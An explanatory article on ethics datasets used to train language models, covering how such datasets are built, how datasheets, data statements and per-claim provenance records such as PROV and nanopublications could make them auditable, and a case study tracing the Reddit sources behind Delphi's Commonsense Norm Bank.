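# Recording sources and compilers' biases in ethics training datasets, and whether this makes the datasets auditable

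## Ethics datasets and what it means to audit them

An ethics dataset is a collection of moral claims, judgements, cases or dilemmas that developers use to train or test an artificial intelligence model, most often a language model. Each entry, or record, typically pairs a text with a verdict, such as a two-line story about someone who keeps a lost wallet and the label "wrong". Compilers choose, write or edit the records, and annotators label them. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) found 45 datasets for assessing how language models judge moral questions. Developers can use the same kind of record for training.

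A model that learns from an ethics dataset takes on somebody's moral views, and people outside the company that built it may want to know whose. To help them find out, some compilers attach a source to every claim, so that a reader can trace it to a text or a person, and state the commitments and interests that may have shaped their choices. How much these practices help with an audit, which is a check by someone other than the maker, depends on what the auditor wants to find out and on how a model learns from text.

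### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text comes next. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. The probability that the model gives to a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in light of the tokens before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training shows the model real text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to make the tokens in that text more probable. The procedure is the same for a moral claim as for a cake recipe. If "wrong" often follows "stealing is" in the training text, the model learns to give "wrong" a higher probability after those words.

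Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model acquires most of its knowledge and abilities from an enormous, general collection of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset that turns the model into an assistant that answers requests. It often begins with written examples of requests and good responses. Many developers then add preference training, in which people or another model compare several responses, and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they preferred.

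Ethics datasets can be used in fine-tuning or pretraining. *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning* (Zeng and Mai, 2026) merges three existing ethics datasets for fine-tuning, formats each record as an instruction with an expected response, and mixes the result with ordinary training examples. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) adds moral reflections to pretraining data. A language model wrote short first-person reflections on 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the collection, following a written list of values and citing its articles where they seemed relevant. The reflections increased the amount of text by only 0.55%.

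When a model sees the reflections during pretraining affects what it learns. Minder and colleagues trained some models on the reflections from the start and others on the same reflections only at the end of pretraining, then fine-tuned all of them identically. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the reflections, the early-trained models ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the late-trained models and models that had seen no reflections ranked learning and creativity highest. The early-trained models also chose the risky option less often than the late-trained ones, by about 4 percentage points in a small model and 19 in a larger one.

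Later training can also remove values that a model learned earlier. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a pretrained model on about 3,000 documents that linked compassion for animals with good outcomes. The model scored 77% on their test of reasoning about animal welfare, against 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison favoured the first model, which was trained on 5.12 million tokens of relevant text against the second's 0.19 million, and its advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. An auditor who knows that a developer used a certain dataset therefore also needs to know when it was used and what training followed.

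### The main kinds of ethics dataset

The simplest ethics datasets consist of labelled scenarios. The best-known example is ETHICS, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It has more than 130,000 examples in five parts: justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. In one commonsense example, the narrator talks loudly in a crowded cinema, which is labelled "morally wrong". In another, the narrator takes a passport when boarding a plane, which is labelled as not wrong.

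Rules of thumb state a norm directly. For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) showed paid online workers 104,000 one-sentence situations, many from advice columns and Reddit forums, and asked what social rules each one brought to mind. They wrote 292,000 rules, including "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". The record also includes workers' judgments of how many people would agree with the rule, how much pressure people feel to follow it, and whether the action is legal.

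A dilemma record offers two courses of action and may not mark either as right. MoralChoice, the dataset used in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), contains 687 clear-cut scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reprints an ambiguous one, in which a driver has hit a deer that now lies badly injured on a forest road. The driver can leave it there or kill it to end its pain.

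Preference comparisons record people's reactions to a model's answers and contain no explicit moral claims. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected them from 1,500 people, with an emphasis on value-laden and controversial subjects. A record in this format might contain a question about assisted dying, answers from two models, and one participant's scores of 82 and 35 on a scale from 1 to 100. Some formats preserve less. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that participants in another dataset, Community Alignment, only picked the best of four answers, so their ranking of the other three is unknown. PRISM also includes something close to a bias declaration from each annotator: according to *PRISM-X* (2026), participants described their values and guiding principles before they rated anything.

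To learn from comparisons, a model gives each item a number, and training pushes the numbers apart until the preferred item has the higher one. Hendrycks and colleagues did this with pairs of scenarios that annotators had ranked by pleasantness. For a more pleasant scenario s₁ and a less pleasant s₂, they minimised

−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and U is the model's score. The penalty is close to zero when s₁ already scores far above s₂, and it grows as s₂ overtakes it.

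The last kind consists of extracts from moral and religious texts. In *Ethical Teachings from World Religions for AI Conscience Design*, Moilanen (2025) published a dataset of teachings from religions including Buddhism, Christianity, Hinduism and Islam. Some records keep the scripture itself, and others turn it into questions. In one record from *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026), the question is why a Muslim should train himself or herself to love doing good, and the reference answer is true happiness. A model's answer that listed good habits, better character, rewards and a contribution to society was marked "incorrect". Anyone contesting that mark needs to know which text or scholar the reference answer is based on. *JaleesBench* (2026), a test of AI assistants as spiritual companions, provides such sources. Its compilers drew every scenario from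 a chapter of a classical Islamic compilation and kept the Qur'anic verses and sayings of the Prophet that the chapter cites.

Models are also trained on moral text that nobody compiled as an ethics dataset. *Modeling the Sacred* (2024) reports that auditors of a preliminary version of MADLAD-400, a large text collection in 498 languages, found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models pretrained with extra text about well-behaved AI systems later behaved better than models that had only the usual fine-tuning.

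### Why a moral label is hard to check

Large datasets contain mistakes whatever their subject. In some of the most widely used ones, including the photograph collection ImageNet, an average of 3.3% of records have wrong labels. People can check whether a photograph shows a zebra by looking at it, but they cannot check a moral label this way, because it records somebody's judgement.

*Scruples* (2020) is a dataset of 32,766 real-life anecdotes from Reddit. In one, a smoker saw a disabled homeless man asking people for cigarettes, walked down a flight of stairs to avoid him, and asked the forum whether this was wrong. Four commenters blamed the smoker and seven blamed the other party. If these votes are reduced to a single label, the label is "right". An auditor can recount the comments and confirm the majority, but the recount doesn't show whether the seven were correct, who they were, or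 whether other people would have voted differently.

*Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) argues that scoring a model as more or less ethical requires correct answers to compare it with. Moral labels can supply those answers only if moral facts exist and annotators have access to them, and philosophers dispute both conditions. Some hold that moral statements express attitudes and are neither true nor false, and others hold that they are all false. In the paper's view, the score instead measures agreement with a particular group of people. Its main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which participants chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A manufacturer whose car matched the average choice could advertise it as the more ethical car, although the match shows only that it agrees with the players. The paper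 proposes talking about "values" instead of "ethics", since values always belong to someone and researchers who use the word have to say whose they mean.

They also answer the objection that a program may be able to learn morality without moral facts, since it can learn to recognise pictures of unicorns even though unicorns do not exist. They reply that unicorn labels work because people agree on what counts as a unicorn. Data on moral conventions are possible in the same way, but a model trained on them has learned some community's conventions, and its makers should describe it in those terms. An auditor can accept this without deciding whether moral facts exist, because even if they do, annotators can get them wrong, and it still matters who the annotators were. Compilers who adopt a philosophical theory in place of popular opinion face the same problem, because, as *Understanding the Process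 of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) observes, the choice of theory is itself a decision about which values to promote.

Many people would argue that some moral judgements are so widely shared that it hardly matters whose they are. Forbes and colleagues suggest that punching someone may be about equally unacceptable across cultures, while the acceptability of greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek varies a great deal. ETHICS is built on widely shared judgements. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing, had other workers relabel the examples, and discarded those with low agreement. They kept a Reddit post only if it had at least 100 votes and 95% of voters agreed. The original annotators came from the United States, Canada and Great Britain, and annotators in India matched 93.9% of the answers in the commonsense test.

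That is good evidence for a common core, though the compilers had already selected the records for agreement and took the remaining 6% as a sign of some cultural disagreement. Ordinary moral life contains much more disagreement. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) describes a collection of 22,451 Reddit dilemmas, each with a consensus score from 1.0 (unanimous) to 0.5 (evenly split). If an auditor asks whose judgement a record reflects, "nearly everyone the compilers asked" is a reasonable answer when the record is clear-cut, but not when it is contested. In both cases the auditor needs to know whom the compilers asked. Clausen and colleagues report that ETHICS has no demographic information about its annotators.

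### Three questions for an audit

An auditor can ask what the data contains and whose views it reflects, whether a given model was trained on it, and what the model learned from it. These are separate questions, and an audit can fail on each for different reasons.

It becomes difficult to find out whose views a dataset carries once compilers reuse each other's work. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes how the Commonsense Norm Bank, which was used to train a moral question-answering model called Delphi, was compiled by reformatting several earlier datasets. Zeng and Mai also combined three datasets, and they kept a field named "source" in every record. But the three datasets used different moral categories, so they trained a small model to fill in the missing labels. If a scenario had no labels from ethical theory, the model supplied six, one for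 each approach on their list. None of the nine fields they describe shows whether a person or a model produced a label. A reader could therefore trace such a record to a real Reddit post and wrongly attribute the model's labels to Reddit users.

Outsiders often have to guess whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset. Researchers who want to test models on unfamiliar cases therefore choose recent material or avoid well-known examples. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses Reddit posts from the first three months of 2025 to reduce overlap with known training collections. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) avoids the trolley problem and other classic dilemmas because they probably appeared in models' pretraining data.

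What a model learns can differ widely from what its training data contains. After training on the pleasantness rankings, one of the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored "Everyone on Earth died" as more pleasant than being in a severe car accident, which a reader of the rankings is unlikely to have predicted. A model can also fail to learn something the data contains. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that standard training methods struggled to learn differing values from PRISM, even though its participants were diverse, because the answers participants chose between were too similar.

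The three main tools compilers can offer an auditor are source traceability, bias declarations and datasheets. Source traceability means that each claim can be traced to an identified source. It is one part of provenance, the recorded history of a piece of data, which also covers who changed the data and how. A bias declaration is a statement by a compiler or annotator of the commitments and interests that may have shaped the data. A datasheet describes the dataset as a whole, including its purpose, how it was made and how it should be used.

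| | What is in the data, and whose views? | Was this model trained on it? | What did the model learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source traceability | A text, person or group behind each claim, which the auditor can look up | Identifiable passages to search for in a training collection | A way to compare the model's answers with the position of each source |
| Bias declaration | Warning of where selection, wording or labels may lean | No direct promise | A list of leanings to test the model for |
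| Datasheet | An account of who made the dataset, why, and from what material | Names, versions and dates to match against a developer's own disclosures | Intended uses and known gaps, which suggest where to test |

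## How a source and a bias declaration are attached to each claim

Compilers can write one document about a whole ethics dataset, or they can attach a source and a bias declaration to every record in it. A single document takes far less work, and the best-known documentation formats in machine learning describe only the dataset as a whole.

### Documents about a whole dataset

Manufacturers of electronic components supply each component with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2021) proposed that dataset makers do the same. They posted a first draft in March 2018 and spent about two years revising its questions for dataset makers, with help from product teams at two US technology companies, a group of lawyers, and dozens of researchers and policy makers. The questions fall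 into seven groups that follow the life of a dataset.

| Group | What the makers describe | What an auditor of an ethics dataset could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Purpose, creators, funders | Whether a church, a university or an AI company paid for the collection |
| Composition | Contents and number of records, known errors, any larger set they come from | Whether the dilemmas are all the posts on a forum or a chosen few |
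| Collection process | How, when and from whom the makers got the data, and what they paid | Whether scholars, forum users or paid workers supplied the judgements |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What the makers removed or changed, and whether they kept the original data | Whether they dropped records on which annotators disagreed |
| Uses | Past uses, and suitable and unsuitable ones | Whether they advise against training a model to give moral advice |
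| Distribution | Who can obtain the data, and on what terms | Whether an outsider may have a copy |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, and what happens to old versions | Whether the version that a developer trained on still exists |

Gebru and colleagues wrote the datasheet questions to make a dataset's creators think about their assumptions and the harm the data could do, and to give its users enough information to choose suitable data. They expect that journalists, consumer advocates and people affected by a trained model may also find datasheets useful. They object to automating the process because that would let a team produce a datasheet without thinking about the answers. For the same reason, they reworded questions that invited a yes or no. They also advise creators to read the questions on composition and collection before gathering any data, while they can still change the plan.

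Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) are more open to automation in *Data Cards*. They worked with 12 teams at a large technology company to develop a template for summarising datasets, and the teams produced 22 cards. The template covers 31 themes, including the original sources of the data, the instructions to labellers and any known biases. They found that software can give more accurate answers than people about statistics and other technical facts. Questions about why the makers included something are hard to automate because the answers depend on unwritten knowledge. The teams found those questions the most difficult, but the answers helped both makers and readers assess risks. The two positions are compatible if software supplies the technical facts and people explain the decisions.

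People can also avoid reflection without any software. Pushkarna and colleagues found that dataset makers tended to copy a finished card from a similar dataset, which spread inaccurate answers from card to card. Makers also wrote "N/A" when they were unsure. A bias declaration would be just as easy to copy, and a reader who saw only one card couldn't tell that it had been copied.

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) distinguishes the speakers who produced a text from the annotators who judged it and from the compilers, whom it calls curators. A data statement gives the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status of speakers and annotators, and any relevant training the annotators had. The paper mentions compilers' demographic details only as an example of what might go under the heading "Other". If a dataset combines older ones,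 its data statement includes theirs in an appendix, which could help readers of a merged collection like the Commonsense Norm Bank work out whose judgements it contains.

One of Bender and Friedman's examples comes close to a bias declaration. It describes who labelled about 19,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy collected to study hate speech. Sixteen of the annotators had years of experience in activism, and the researchers chose them for their understanding of intersectional feminism, which studies how sexism, racism and other forms of disadvantage combine. Of these sixteen, thirteen were women, eleven gave their ethnicity as white European, and twelve were native Danish speakers. Another 1,065 annotators were online workers, and the example gives only their country of residence. A reader who suspects that activists label tweets differently can see that the dataset contains both kinds of annotator.

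*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) concentrates on online annotators and argues that dataset makers wrongly treat them as interchangeable. Its questions cover which parts of a task are subjective, whose perspectives the makers sought or screened out, where annotators disagreed, and how individual answers became final labels. In a hypothetical example, researchers who want to label 20,000 tweets for toxicity recruit people who have experienced online harassment. The researchers then exclude anyone who fails to label as toxic several tweets that the researchers consider clearly toxic. This builds the researchers' own view into the labels, which a reader who saw only the annotators' demographics would not know. The makers of ETHICS similarly discarded examples on which workers disagreed.

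The Partnership on AI's industry guidance, the *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, draws on datasheets and data statements and adds a heading for the types and sources of judgement calls. But none of these formats has a standard question about the compilers' moral commitments, and all of them describe a dataset as a whole. Even if a datasheet states that a third of the claims come from religious texts, a reader can't find out which text a particular claim came from, who worded it, or what that person thinks about the subject.

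### The history of a single claim

Answering such questions requires a separate history for each claim. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, has a general model for such histories, called PROV, with three basic parts. An entity, such as a document or a dataset, is a thing "with some fixed aspects", according to the standard as quoted in the documentation of the prov software library. An activity happens over a period of time and uses, changes or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an activity.

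*PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains the model with a newspaper article about crime. A blogger called Betty thinks she has found an error in the article's chart and looks up the chart's provenance. One activity produced crime figures grouped by region from a government dataset and a list of regions, and a second activity produced the chart from those figures. Derek took part in both on behalf of a company, Chart Generators Inc. Betty can now compare the chart with the regional figures and the regional figures with the government's data, and she knows whom to ask about a mismatch.

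In PROV, each revision of a text is a new entity linked to the previous version. PROV also has a specific link for quotations, which distinguishes them from material adapted in other ways. Both are useful for moral texts. If a compiler quotes a forum post that its author later rewrites, the record can still identify the version the compiler saw.

Scientists already attach histories of this kind to individual claims, in a format called the nanopublication. The assertion is the claim itself, the provenance describes how somebody arrived at it, and the publication information records who created the record, when and from what. In an example from *Nanopublications* (Kuhn, Meroño-Peñuela and colleagues, 2018), the assertion is that a woodpecker of the species *Picoides villosus* ate a beetle of the genus *Ips* in a conifer wood in 1962. The provenance points to a study in a paper from 1985, and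 the publication information shows that a program made the record in 2017 from a database credited to Allen Hurlbert. A reader who doubts the claim can investigate each step separately.

Nanopublications also make tampering detectable. The web address of each one includes a code calculated from its entire content. If anyone changes the content, the code no longer matches, so an auditor can check whether a record is the one a developer cited.

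This history takes up much more space than the claim. Nanopublications consist of triples, which are statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "woodpecker eats beetle". Kuhn and colleagues counted 379 million triples in 10.8 million nanopublications, mostly about diseases, genes, proteins and drugs. Of these triples, 61 million, or 16%, state the claims. The average nanopublication has fewer than six triples for the claim and more than eleven for its provenance.

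Moral claims require some changes to the format. Few of them can be written as triples, but *Broadening the Scope of Nanopublications* (2013) proposes allowing plain English sentences wherever a formal version is impractical. The person who holds a moral view is also rarely the person who enters it in a dataset, and the provenance vocabulary described in *PAV ontology* (2013) has separate terms for the author of a claim and the creator of the record.

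Records also need a place for disagreement. *Semantic Units* (2023) describes a related format, the micropublication, which links a claim to supporting and contradicting evidence. *Nanopublication-Based Semantic Publishing and Reviewing* (2022) points out that nanopublications can contain reviews, so critics can respond in the same format. PROV has no dedicated field for a bias declaration, but it lets people add their own details to the description of an agent, such as Derek's name and email address in the newspaper example. Compilers could add a bias declaration in the same way.

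### A record about eating animals

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham discussed animals in a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). Opponents of meat-eating often quote its most famous words, "Can they suffer?", but in the same footnote Bentham defended eating animals on the grounds that "we are the better for it, and they are never the worse". He could see no reason to allow people to torment them.

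The record below turns this footnote into a sourced claim. The three texts it cites are real, but the compilers, their project and the dates are fictional.

| Field | Entry | Part of the nanopublication |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | It is permissible to eat animals, but not to torment them. | Assertion |
| Exact source passage | Bentham, *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, 1789, chapter 17, footnote on animals | Provenance |
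| Quotation or paraphrase | Paraphrase, with the full text of the footnote beside it | Provenance |
| Who holds the view | Jeremy Bentham, writing in the 1780s | Provenance |
| Opposing sources | Peter Singer, *Animal Liberation*, 1975, chapter 4, which argues for vegetarianism; the *Acaranga Sutra*, a Jain scripture, book 1, lecture 4, which forbids killing living creatures | Provenance, with links to the contradicting claims |
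| Compiler | Compiler A, for a university project | Publication information |
| Bias declaration | Vegetarian for ten years; donates to an animal-protection charity; trained in utilitarian ethics; reads Jain texts only in English | Publication information |
| Edits | Version 1, 3 March: "It is permissible to eat animals." Version 2, 10 March: Compiler B added the words about torment after reading the whole footnote. | Publication information |

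In PROV terms, the footnote and the two versions of the claim are entities. Compiler A's paraphrasing is an activity that used the footnote and produced version 1. Compiler B's revision is another activity, which used version 1 and the footnote and produced version 2. Both compilers are agents who acted on behalf of the university. A reader can therefore raise objections to the wording about torment with Compiler B and ask Compiler A why the dataset includes Bentham.

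Compiler A needs to write the declaration only once, because each record can link to it. If A starts eating meat again, later records can link to a new version, while older records still link to the version that was true at the time. Declarations can also name the subjects on which a commitment matters, since A's vegetarianism is relevant to this record but hardly to one about keeping promises. Bias declarations assume that compilers know their own biases well enough to declare them, and whether they do is a question for psychological studies.

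### What an auditor can find out

A datasheet contains the totals that its makers thought of reporting. If every claim has a record, auditors can choose their own categories and combine them. They could ask, for example:

- What share of the claims about animals comes from one tradition, or from one compiler?
- Which claims have no opposing source?
- Which paraphrases concern a subject on which the compiler has declared an interest, and have had no second reader?
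- Which claims depend on a translation that scholars have since corrected?
- Which records have changed since a developer trained a model on them?

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 claims about eating animals. Compiler A wrote 600 of them, of which 420 condemn the practice. Compiler B, who declares no commitment on the subject, wrote 400, of which 160 condemn it. A datasheet might report that 58% of the claims condemn eating animals. The records show that the figure is 70% for A and 40% for B.

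The gap doesn't prove that A's vegetarianism influenced the selection, because A may have worked on Jain and Buddhist texts while B worked on European philosophy. An auditor can test this by comparing the two compilers within each tradition, then reading the claims where a gap remains. Sorting claims into traditions takes judgement too, since Bentham could count as utilitarian, British or secular. But the record includes the person and the passage, so auditors who reject the compilers' categories can use others.

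A fuller history would also have shown which labels in Zeng and Mai's merged dataset came from a model, because PROV would record text collection and labelling as separate activities with separate agents.

### Attribution and correctness

In the woodpecker record, the source reports what a bird ate, so it is evidence that the claim is true. By contrast, a genuine source for a moral claim shows only that someone held the view. Bentham's footnote is evidence of what Bentham thought, but it leaves open whether eating animals is permissible. Citing ten more philosophers who agreed with him would show only that the view has more supporters, and an opponent could cite ten others. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026), which proposes similar records for high-stakes official decisions, warns that linking a claim of any kind to evidence does not guarantee that the claim is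 correct.

For some datasets, attribution is most of what matters. If compilers want a model to know what a classical Islamic collection teaches about visiting the sick, a passage from that collection can show that a claim about its teaching is right, though scholars may still disagree about what the passage requires today. Compilers create a problem when they present a sourced claim simply as true and a model learns it that way.

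Compilers can separate the question of who held a view from whether it is correct by wording the claim as an attribution ("Bentham held that…") and putting any argument for the view in a separate field, next to the opposing sources. Moghaddam's design also requires every claim either to link to evidence or to carry the label "assumption", and a person has to approve each assumption. Under this rule, a compiler who added a claim to an ethics dataset out of personal conviction would have to label it an assumption.

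Auditors face a similar problem when they assess the records themselves, since a completed field may be wrong. *TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi et al., 2025), which compares the documentation of datasets that contain human voices, distinguishes a plain "yes" from "yes with evidence or justification". Documentation that only mentions that people took part voluntarily earns a "yes", while documentation that also reproduces the message they received earns the higher grade. Hutiri and colleagues stress that both grades concern the information in the documentation, and that an auditor still has to judge whether the dataset meets the standard. On this scale, a record marked "paraphrase checked" would earn a "yes", and one that included the checker's name and comments would earn the higher grade.

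### Accurate citations and slanted selection

A compiler can slant a dataset without a single false citation. Suppose that half of the passages in the literature on eating animals condemn it and half allow it. A compiler includes 45% of the passages that condemn it and 5% of those that allow it. The effect follows from a simple formula:

odds in the dataset = odds in the literature × (inclusion rate for condemning passages ÷ inclusion rate for permissive passages)

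Half the claims in the literature condemn eating animals, but the dataset includes those claims at nine times the rate of the others, so they make up 90% of its claims. An auditor who looked up every source would still find all of them genuine.

Readers can't detect a compiler's slant from the records alone, because the records cover only the passages the compiler kept. To address this, the compiler can also log the rejected passages, with a reason for each, or set a selection rule in advance, such as taking every passage on the subject from a particular anthology. The anthology's editor also made choices, but a reader can at least identify the editor and examine the book.

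Such a rule belongs in the document for the whole dataset. Datasheets include a question about whether the records are a sample of a larger set, and data statements begin with the reasons for choosing the texts. In Bender and Friedman's hate-speech example, about 23% of the tweets were reactions to an Australian television programme, *My Kitchen Rules*. The data statement explains why, because it includes the researchers' search terms, one of which was "MKR". Someone who read only the tweets would notice the cooking programme but would have to guess why it was there.

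The field for opposing sources is a limited check on bias, because the compiler chooses those sources too. A vegetarian compiler could set Singer's book-length argument against a careless remark in a newspaper column. It would be fairer to let a second compiler, who has declared a contrary bias, choose the opposing sources. CrowdWorkSheets suggests a useful question for both compilers: which perspectives did they consider harmful to include, and how did they screen them out?

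### Paraphrases and records written by models

A paraphrase can misstate a view even when its reference is exact. A compiler who knew only Bentham's question "Can they suffer?" might record that Bentham considered it wrong to eat animals. The author, book, chapter and footnote would all be correct, but the claim would contradict the footnote. Quoting the question directly offers limited protection, since it gives the wrong impression on its own. The record therefore needs enough of the surrounding text for a second person to check the claim.

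It isn't obvious who that second person should be. Díaz and colleagues cite a study in which Aroyo and Welty asked people whether a text expressed a relation between medical terms. Experts were more likely than non-experts to find relations that the text did not express, because they already knew the relations were true. A Bentham scholar might similarly read a familiar doctrine into a passage, while a non-expert may not notice that an author is summarising an opponent's view. Compilers could use both, asking the non-expert what the passage states and the scholar what it means in context.

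When a language model writes a record, the model is the source of the wording, even if the record cites a book. Models sometimes invent references or cite real passages that do not support the claim. Moghaddam therefore proposes storing four things with every item a model has written: the model and its version, the version of the prompt, the documents that a search supplied to the model, and any changes by a human editor. PROV can accommodate this because it counts programs as agents. A separate program rejects any item that is missing any of these details. It also rejects claims that have neither evidence nor the label "assumption", and it requires conflicts between claims to be recorded explicitly as rebuttals.

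Moghaddam supports the design with worked examples and has not tested it on real decisions. The program can confirm that a claim links to a document from an approved collection, but it doesn't check whether the document supports the claim, so a person still has to read the source. For example, a model that cited Bentham's footnote for the view that eating animals is wrong would pass, even though the footnote doesn't support that view.

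A model's record needs a substitute for the bias declaration too, since a model has no charity donations or career to declare. The record could instead name the company that developed the model and include any values written into its instructions. For example, whoever wrote or chose the list of values behind Minder and colleagues' moral reflections is effectively a compiler and could add their own declaration.

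### How long it takes

Bender and Friedman estimate that writing a data statement takes no more than two to three hours once the information is to hand. Documenting every claim takes far longer. As an illustration, suppose that a compiler needs ten minutes to find the exact passage, word the claim, name an opposing source and enter the details:

hours of work = minutes per record × number of records ÷ 60

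| Number of records | Hours at ten minutes each | Years of work for one person, at 1,800 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 167 | 0.1 |
| 130,000, about the size of ETHICS | 21,667 | 12 |
| 51.4 million, the number of documents with reflections in the data of Minder and colleagues | 8.6 million | 4,800 |

The ten-minute figure is an assumption, and a religious passage with several competing translations could easily take an hour. At either speed, people can document a small collection claim by claim, and a large company could afford to do the same for a dataset the size of ETHICS, but nobody could do it for millions of model-generated texts.

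Software can reduce the work by recording dates, versions and compilers' names, and by storing a book's details once for all the claims that come from it. People then only have to do the parts that Gebru and colleagues would not want to automate, such as explaining why a passage is in the dataset.

Checking costs less than compiling, because an auditor can take a random sample. At five minutes per record, 400 records take about 33 hours. The auditor can then estimate the share of faulty paraphrases to within about five percentage points, with 95% confidence, however large the dataset is:

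1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.049

A sample of 400 records is much less useful for finding rare faults. If one record in a thousand is faulty, the chance that the sample contains no faulty records is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67%. Compilers with a limited budget could write full records for contested claims and shorter ones for claims that almost nobody disputes, such as the claim that keeping a lost wallet is wrong.

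## Cases: what tracing the sources of existing ethics datasets showed

In 2021 a group of critics traced the sources of the Commonsense Norm Bank, the ethics dataset used to train the Delphi model. They found that seemingly separate datasets overlapped and that much of the material originally came from one website. They published this work as *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) and revised it as *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022).

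Cases like this can prove that tracing finds real faults, but they can't show how much a fault changes a model trained on the data. They also can't show how common such faults are, because critics choose prominent datasets. Several newer datasets disclose more about their sources and makers, though something in each is still hard for an auditor to check.

### Delphi and its training data

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi as a model that predicts how people would judge everyday situations. Delphi labelled killing a bear "wrong", killing a bear to save a child "okay", and killing a bear to please a child "wrong". A public demonstration received more than four million queries.

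The method follows the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to start with many people's judgements of particular cases and look for patterns in them, instead of starting with moral principles. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the journal version of their work, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) argue that this reduces the influence of the researchers' own values, but accept that it can't remove it entirely.

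Delphi learned its moral judgements from the Norm Bank, which has 1.7 million records. On records it had not seen in training, it gave the recorded judgement 92.8% of the time. Talat and colleagues point out that even a model with a perfect score would only reproduce the judgements of the people who supplied the data, at the time they supplied them. To know whose morality Delphi learned, we therefore have to find out who those people were.

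### Five datasets with one main source

Delphi's developers assembled the Norm Bank from five existing datasets. They used ETHICS, Scruples and Social-Chem-101, which is Forbes and colleagues' collection of rules of thumb. They also used Moral Stories, a set of seven-sentence stories that include a moral and an immoral action, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a set of social media posts that annotators labelled for offensiveness.

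Talat and colleagues found that all five datasets took at least some of their situations from Reddit. The forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault, supplied all or much of the material for Scruples, Social-Chem-101 and Moral Stories. The Moral Stories writers also worked from Social-Chem-101 material, so a reader who sees an action condemned in both datasets could mistake one source for two independent ones.

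Reddit users strongly influenced which situations the Norm Bank covers, but the judgements of those situations came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Where the original papers describe these workers, most were white Americans.

In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues report how many records came from four of the datasets. Scruples supplied pairs of actions for a separate task, in which Delphi chose the more acceptable action in each pair.

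| Dataset | Records in the Norm Bank | Approximate share | Where the situations came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-Chem-101 | 1.5 million | 89% | Reddit forums and advice columns, among other sources |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | 9% | Stories that annotators wrote from Social-Chem-101 material |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 28,000 | 2% | Social media posts, some from Reddit |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | 1% | Short scenarios that annotators wrote |

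Social-Chem-101 and the stories derived from it make up about 97% of these records, which nobody could guess from a list of five names.

The Norm Bank also has many more records than human judgements. Social-Chem-101 contains 292,000 rules, so there are about five records for every rule. Jiang and colleagues used software to produce most of the extra records. For example, they took the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" and added a version that calls the same act rude, with the answer "no, it is kind". They also turned statements into questions, combined actions with different circumstances, and varied the grammar and punctuation. The 12,000 stories in Moral Stories became 144,000 records in a similar way. One annotator's careless judgement could therefore appear in several records, and an auditor who didn't know this might count it as the opinion of several people.

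Tracing sources only at the level of whole datasets can also mislead. Talat and colleagues correctly report that part of ETHICS comes from Reddit. But the Reddit posts are its long scenarios, and Jiang and colleagues used only short ones in the Norm Bank, so the Reddit part never entered it. A source attached to each record would have shown this.

The critics also seem to have been wrong about how the Norm Bank was labelled. In their first version, Talat and colleagues wrote that three online workers had checked model-generated judgements for it and that the majority vote became the label. According to the journal version of the Delphi paper, Jiang and colleagues used this procedure to test 1,000 of the finished model's answers. Talat and colleagues left the passage out of their published version. Because there was no history for each record, even careful outsiders had to reconstruct the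 labelling process from a long technical paper.

### Judgements that are not about morality

Talat and colleagues also objected that the data mix moral judgements with other kinds of judgement. Delphi's output for drinking soy milk if you are allergic to soy was "bad", which is a judgement about health. Its output for drinking coffee was "you shouldn't" both for Mormons, which is about a religious rule, and for pregnant women, which is about health.

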